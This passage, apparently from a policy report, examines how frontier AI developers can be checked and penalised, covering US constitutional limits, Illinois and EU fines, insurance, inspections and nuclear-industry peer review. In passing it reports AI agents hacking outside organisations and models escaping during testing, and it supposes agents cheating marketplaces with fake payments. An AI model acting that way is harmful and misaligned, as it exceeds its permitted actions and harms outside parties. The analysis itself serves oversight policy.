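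Using private auditors does not necessarily avoid these limits. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them, although it upheld the tests as reasonable. A court might also treat a compulsory AI audit as a government search, especially under the FRONTIER Act, which would require the IVO to send its report to the government.

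The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. But in 1984 the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker acted voluntarily when it knew the rules and submitted test data in exchange for permission to sell its product, even though it could not sell the product otherwise. A developer that had to hand over secrets before releasing a model might therefore get no compensation.

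#### Speech and publication

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose facts about their products if the facts are uncontroversial and the requirement is not too burdensome. Illinois can therefore probably make a developer publish whether it ran the tests it promised, as its law does. Requiring a company to judge how dangerous its product is would be more open to challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court treated these assessments as compelled speech even though the companies did not have to publish them.

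That decision does not bind courts in Illinois, and it concerned opinions about which content is harmful. A report on whether thieves could steal a model's weights is more technical. But a law requiring developers to state the probability that their model would cause a catastrophe could face a similar challenge, because experts disagree about that probability.

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish, so requiring approval before release raises a further question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment safeguards. These might resemble the safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case, which held that Maryland could not ban a film unless the censor promptly went to court and proved its case, and that any ban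 before the court's decision had to be brief.

#### Power in private hands

Governments can use private verifiers but can give them only limited power to make the rules. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for the whole industry, partly because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law in which private boards proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve or change them. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the responsible agency kept final authority over decisions.

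The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this pattern, because public officials would set the minimum requirements and only they could suspend a model. Compulsory insurance through a single mutual would be riskier. If the law banned uninsured developers and their competitors ran the only insurer, those competitors could effectively shut a developer down. A right to appeal to a public body would help. States have their own versions of this rule, so a state scheme might face a stricter or more lenient test.

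### Can a law be less coercive than a request?

A developer that consents to a check by government officials gives up much of this protection, because it usually cannot claim later that they searched it unlawfully. The government can also request a check without a published standard or a vote in Congress.

Courts sometimes examine whether an official request was backed by a threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered allegations that a New York regulator had offered to be lenient with Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing somebody's speech. OpenAI could try a similar argument if officials had threatened it, but it would have to prove the threat, persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, and sue a government whose goodwill it needs. Customers who had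 to wait for GPT-5.6 would find it even harder to sue, because they would have to show that the government caused the delay, rather than OpenAI's own decision.

| | Request to OpenAI | Export-control order to Anthropic | Illinois's audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company know the standard in advance? | No published standard | No | Yes, though the law leaves auditors some discretion |
| What could refusal cost? | Unknown | Heavy fines, and prison for individuals who deliberately break export law | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
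| Who could overrule the officials? | Probably nobody, unless the company could prove a threat | A court, on limited grounds | A court |

Suppose officials ask a developer to limit a release, which would cost it $100 million. The developer fears that if it refuses, officials will take its best model offline for 19 days, about as long as Fable was unavailable. The model earns $30 million a day, so the developer could lose $570 million. It should agree if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 18 percent. Officials don't have to make a threat, and may not intend to retaliate. By comparison, the first fine for refusing an Illinois audit would probably be less than the cost of the audit.

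A request can therefore put more pressure on a company than a legal duty does. But in this example, the government making the request can withdraw a model, while the state imposing the duty can only levy a modest fine. A statute that let officials block any release would be at least as coercive as the request. A law also applies to every company that meets its thresholds, including some that officials would never have contacted. If officials had no way to retaliate, a developer could ignore their request without consequence.

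Export control law is itself a statute, so an act of Congress does not guarantee a fair process. Fairness depends more on whether the law sets a standard that developers can read in advance, requires officials to show their evidence, and gives a court time to intervene. A developer that knows its model meets the standard, and trusts the courts to enforce that standard, can refuse further demands with little fear of retaliation.

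Some companies seem to prefer a statutory process. In response to the order, Anthropic repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the administration's plans for vetting models made some in the industry long for Biden-style regulation. Their preference doesn't prove that a law would be fairer to everyone, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that might keep smaller rivals out. Just Security argues that well-connected companies may also like informal deals, as long as they trust their influence over officials.

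A court hearing takes time, and a model that can help hackers could do a lot of damage in a week. Conner accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but only with disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Congress could, for example, let the Commerce Department stop a release for seven days, after which the department would have to prove the danger to a judge, who could see classified evidence in private. Under that rule, Anthropic would still have had to withdraw Fable on 12 June, but the government would have had to defend its evidence by 19 June.

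## What follows a refused or failed check

The export-control order took Anthropic's models offline within hours. Most penalties for avoiding or failing a check take effect much more slowly, and several apply only after somebody has suffered harm. A developer can refuse a check, take it and fail, or cheat by hiding something from the verifier. Cheating doesn't always carry the heaviest penalty, though it should, because a false pass misleads everyone who relies on it.

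### From a higher premium to a withdrawal order

| Consequence | Who can impose it | How fast | Whether it can stop a dangerous deployment before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher premium | An insurer | Usually at renewal | Only if the premium exceeds what the deployment earns |
| Lost coverage | An insurer | At renewal, or earlier if the law and the policy allow | Yes, if customers or the law insist on coverage |
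| Denied claim | An insurer, though a court or adjudicator can overrule it | After the harm | Only by making clients more careful beforehand |
| Withdrawn certificate | The certifier | Within days of learning about a problem | Only if customers then stop using the system |
| Lost legal protection | A court | Often years after the harm | Only by making developers more careful beforehand |
| Fine | A court, if Illinois's Attorney General sues; the European Commission | Months or years | Only by making developers more careful beforehand |
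| Withdrawal order | The US Commerce Department, through export controls; the European Commission | Within hours in Anthropic's case; the EU rule sets no timetable | Yes, unless people have already downloaded the model |

A higher premium rarely stops a deployment. If an agent earns its owner $1 million a year and a failed test raises the premium from $200,000 to $300,000, the owner will probably keep running it and fix the fault later to save money.

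Losing coverage can take effect much faster if customers check for coverage. An insurer of the kind Hu and Chen propose could revoke an agent's credential, and users who check credentials before each job would stop hiring the agent that day. The insurer would lose its stake only later, if an adjudicator found misbehaviour. Cancelling ordinary business insurance is slower, because many US states let an insurer cancel a policy before it expires only for listed reasons and after giving notice.

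Insurers can also refuse to pay a client who has broken the policy's terms, a power Trout lists among their tools against carelessness. This is probably the harshest private penalty for cheating. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to void the cyber policy of an Illinois electronics company that had claimed to use multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers had found that the company used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

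That case should discourage other applicants from lying. But if an AI developer lied to its insurer and its model then injured bystanders, denying the claim could leave the victims unpaid. A compulsory insurance law could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

A certifier can act quickly once it knows about a problem, but it may take a while to find out. Testers repeat the AIUC-1 tests at least quarterly, so an agent that became dangerous the day after a test could keep its certificate for about three months. Developers lose any legal protection even later, when a court rules on a lawsuit, and California's enacted law gives them very little.

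### When a fine is large enough to deter

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish a violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the violation.

The Illinois General Assembly's Act limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for a company at the Act's $500 million revenue threshold, and about 26 minutes of sales for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

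A developer can hardly hide a missing audit, since it has to publish the report, so the probability of detection, p, is close to 1. The fine may still be too small to deter refusal. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer that refuses one every year for five years saves $25 million. If a court counts one violation a year, the developer pays at most $13 million in fines.

A developer that skips a month of promised safety tests and releases its model before a rival might gain $200 million, far more than any plausible fine under the Act. However, the Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted 20 skipped tests separately, the maximum fine would rise to $58 million.

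The Act may also give a developer a reason to lie. A developer that admits breaking its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it makes a false statement to hide the breach and the state finds out, it could owe up to $3 million more. At those maximum fines, lying costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. An auditor with access to the developer's records could raise that chance well above 25 percent, which is a good reason to require audits even when the fines are small.

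New York has the same limits on fines as Illinois, while California's limit is $1 million, even for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that broke a promise in a framework it used for all three states could be fined by each, but the total for a first violation would be at most $3 million.

From January 2027, Illinois also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the Act doesn't give anyone the power to order a model off the market.

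The EU can impose much larger fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table treats one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

| Maximum fine | Developer with revenue of $500 million | Developer with revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
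| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | $3 million |
| European Union | $15 million | $600 million |
| White House Accord | None | None |

The same EU limit on fines applies to refusing the Commission access to a model, supplying misleading information and breaking the substantive rules, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. Appealing is risky because the Court of Justice can increase the fine.

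A fine of $600 million would outweigh a gain of $200 million if the chance of punishment were above one in three. The actual chance may be lower, because the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But employees and customers can help to expose violations. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on others' models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

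The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may first hold talks with the developer and make any promises of safeguards binding. If the developer refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission can fine it, up to the same 3 percent limit. A developer with revenue of $20 billion whose model earned $30 million a day would recover the maximum fine of $600 million in 20 days. The power to withdraw a model is therefore limited unless the Commission can fine the developer repeatedly or get others to stop offering the model.

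After OpenAI's agents hacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, but it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This may be because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers who place them on the market, and a model still being tested may never have been released.

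The Accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise, so F is zero even if everyone notices. Mascellino reports that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely advertised an audit could face a case for deceiving consumers, but one that quietly hired no auditor would mainly risk embarrassment.

### Why a small fine can still matter

Embarrassment can be a substantial penalty. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules, generally when the penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to estimate the effect of publicity on other workplaces, and found that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Other workplaces within about three miles of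 the publicized one had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

However, there was no improvement in areas with weak unions. Bad publicity probably helped workers demand changes, but only if they had enough bargaining power. The effect of publicity about a frontier developer would similarly depend on people who could penalise the company. Its engineers might be able to do so by leaving, because rivals would be glad to hire them. Customers might not leave over a danger that mainly threatens strangers, especially if redactions removed the worst details from the published audit. DLA Piper considers it unclear whether published reports will affect companies that build on the audited models.

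A fine can also help injured people who sue under other laws. Suppose the state proves that a developer left its model weights less secure than it had promised, and thieves later use the weights in an attack. If the state's evidence raises the victims' chance of winning $500 million from 40 to 50 percent, it adds $50 million to the developer's expected costs, which is 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation.

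Insurers may raise premiums too. A developer that pays $10 million a year for coverage would pay an extra $6 million if its premium rose 20 percent for three years. An insurer might also stop covering the kind of harm that the violation made more likely. These reactions make Illinois's small fines a stronger deterrent, but mostly for developers that buy insurance and worry about lawsuits.

### What inspections have achieved elsewhere

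Regulators can also deter violations by inspecting more often. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied safety inspections in California, where the regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

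Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries a year and 26 percent lower injury costs, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers measured injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep better injury logs, which can make an inspected workplace look more dangerous. They found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or firms' survival. About 4.4 percent of inspected firms and 5.6 percent of the others had closed by 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

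The study covered firms with a single workplace and at least ten employees. It measured the effect of being inspected, but not how the possibility of inspection affected other firms, as Levine (2012) explained in congressional testimony of the same title. The total benefit of having inspectors may therefore be larger than the study measured.

The evidence from federal inspections is less clear. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports on a randomised study of 13,251 workplaces. The analysis planned in advance found 4 percent fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces, just short of statistical significance. This estimate is conservative because about a quarter of the comparison workplaces were also inspected within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later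 estimated a 9 percent reduction over five years. The 4 percent figure deserves at least as much weight, because researchers who choose a method after seeing the data can unintentionally favour one that gives a stronger result.

The 2023 study also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. AI regulators don't yet have comparable injury records to guide them. The findings probably apply best to failures of AI agents that are common enough to measure.

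OSHA also runs a voluntary programme, whose members have far fewer injuries than average. Levine warned Congress that this doesn't show the programme works, because companies need a below-average injury rate to join and stay in. If 100 average companies adopted useless safety methods, some would have fewer injuries two years later by luck. If only those companies could join, the methods would appear to have worked. An AI certificate that required a clean record could likewise appear effective even if it did nothing to improve safety.

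Voluntary promises seem to work better under close supervision. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence.

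This suggests that regulators should inspect often but avoid using threats to extract promises. But no federal inspector routinely checks whether the companies that signed the Accord keep it. Some may keep their promises anyway, but Short and Toffel's study of facilities gives little reason to expect that the least careful companies would.

### How US nuclear operators inspect one another

US nuclear operators combine voluntary peer inspection with insurance and a public regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a nonprofit that the industry founded in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

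1. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes staff from other operators. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares the plant with INPO's standards.
2. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn one another's results at a yearly meeting.
3. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators, covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.
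4. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants. It can fine an operator, order a shutdown or revoke a licence.

Nuclear operators have reason to care about one another's safety because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and the Price-Anderson Act would make each help pay for it. Confidential ratings let an operator discuss its mistakes without giving critics evidence to use against it.

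The industry's record improved after 1979. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. But the public regulator also became stricter during that decade, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from INPO.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania better shows how peer pressure and public regulation depend on each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the case in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote a harsh letter about the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure had achieved little before the shutdown, but afterwards it helped bring about changes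 that went beyond punishing the operators.

INPO would probably be much weaker without compulsory regulation. Membership is formally voluntary, but the law requires nuclear operators to carry property insurance, so an operator that left INPO could lose its insurer and eventually its right to run a reactor. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on companies' concern for a shared reputation, but it carried no such threat and did not clearly reduce pollution.

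Even industry and public inspection together can fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the public inspectors had missed it, and the regulator had let the plant run for several weeks past the shutdown deadline its staff first wanted. The regulator later fined the operator $5.45 million, but the two-year shutdown cost about $600 million. The threat of closure is a much stronger deterrent than the fine, if operators believe the regulator will carry it out.

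Frontier developers could copy parts of this system. A mutual like the one Trout proposes, for example, could make inspections a condition of coverage. But most US electricity companies were local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by showing one another how their plants worked. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so they would lose more by sharing such details. They also have no US regulator equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant under published rules.

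### Agents that change identity and developers abroad

Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI agent can avoid a penalty by changing its name or moving to another country. This weakens both private and public sanctions.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for people who trade online. If anyone can get a new name for free, others have to treat every newcomer with some distrust. Otherwise, cheats would lose nothing by starting again under a new name. This distrust puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage too.

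For example, a marketplace might limit new agents to small jobs, on which they earn $400 less per job than established agents. If the limit lasts 20 jobs, an agent that abandons its name loses $8,000, more than the $6,000 the purchasing agent could gain from one fake payment. But if an agent loses its name in only half of all cases of cheating, the expected penalty falls to $4,000, and the limit has to last more than 30 jobs for the penalty to exceed the gain. Every honest new agent would then give up more than $12,000 before it could compete on equal terms.

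Linking each agent to a verified person or company would burden honest owners less. Each new agent would carry its owner's record, and an insurer or court would know whom to pursue. Friedman and Resnick suggest something similar, an identifier that a person can obtain only once and that need not reveal their identity. A law could require such identifiers, but it would be hard to enforce against anonymous owners. Marketplaces and payment companies are easier to find, so the law could require them to refuse agents without an identifier. Some owners could still hire other people to register for them.

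Developers abroad are easier to identify than anonymous agents, but they may be just as hard to punish. The European Commission says the EU's rules apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. DLA Piper notes that Illinois's Act sets no minimum level of activity in the state. But a developer outside the EU that gives away its model and has no money or staff in Europe could ignore a European fine. Even if it agreed to recall the model, people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

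Governments can put more pressure on companies within their reach, such as cloud providers that host the model and businesses that use it. Insurers can refuse to cover, for example, a hospital that relies on an unchecked foreign model. Both give foreign developers who want those customers a reason to accept checks. They do little about a criminal who runs a downloaded copy at home, or about an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory abroad.

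Checks on those laboratories would need the cooperation of the governments where they operate. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended peer inspection across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members include operators in the United States, Russia and China, but only national regulators can close their plants. Tokyo Electric belonged to the association when three of its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011, and Japan's regulator had not made the company prepare for a large enough tsunami.
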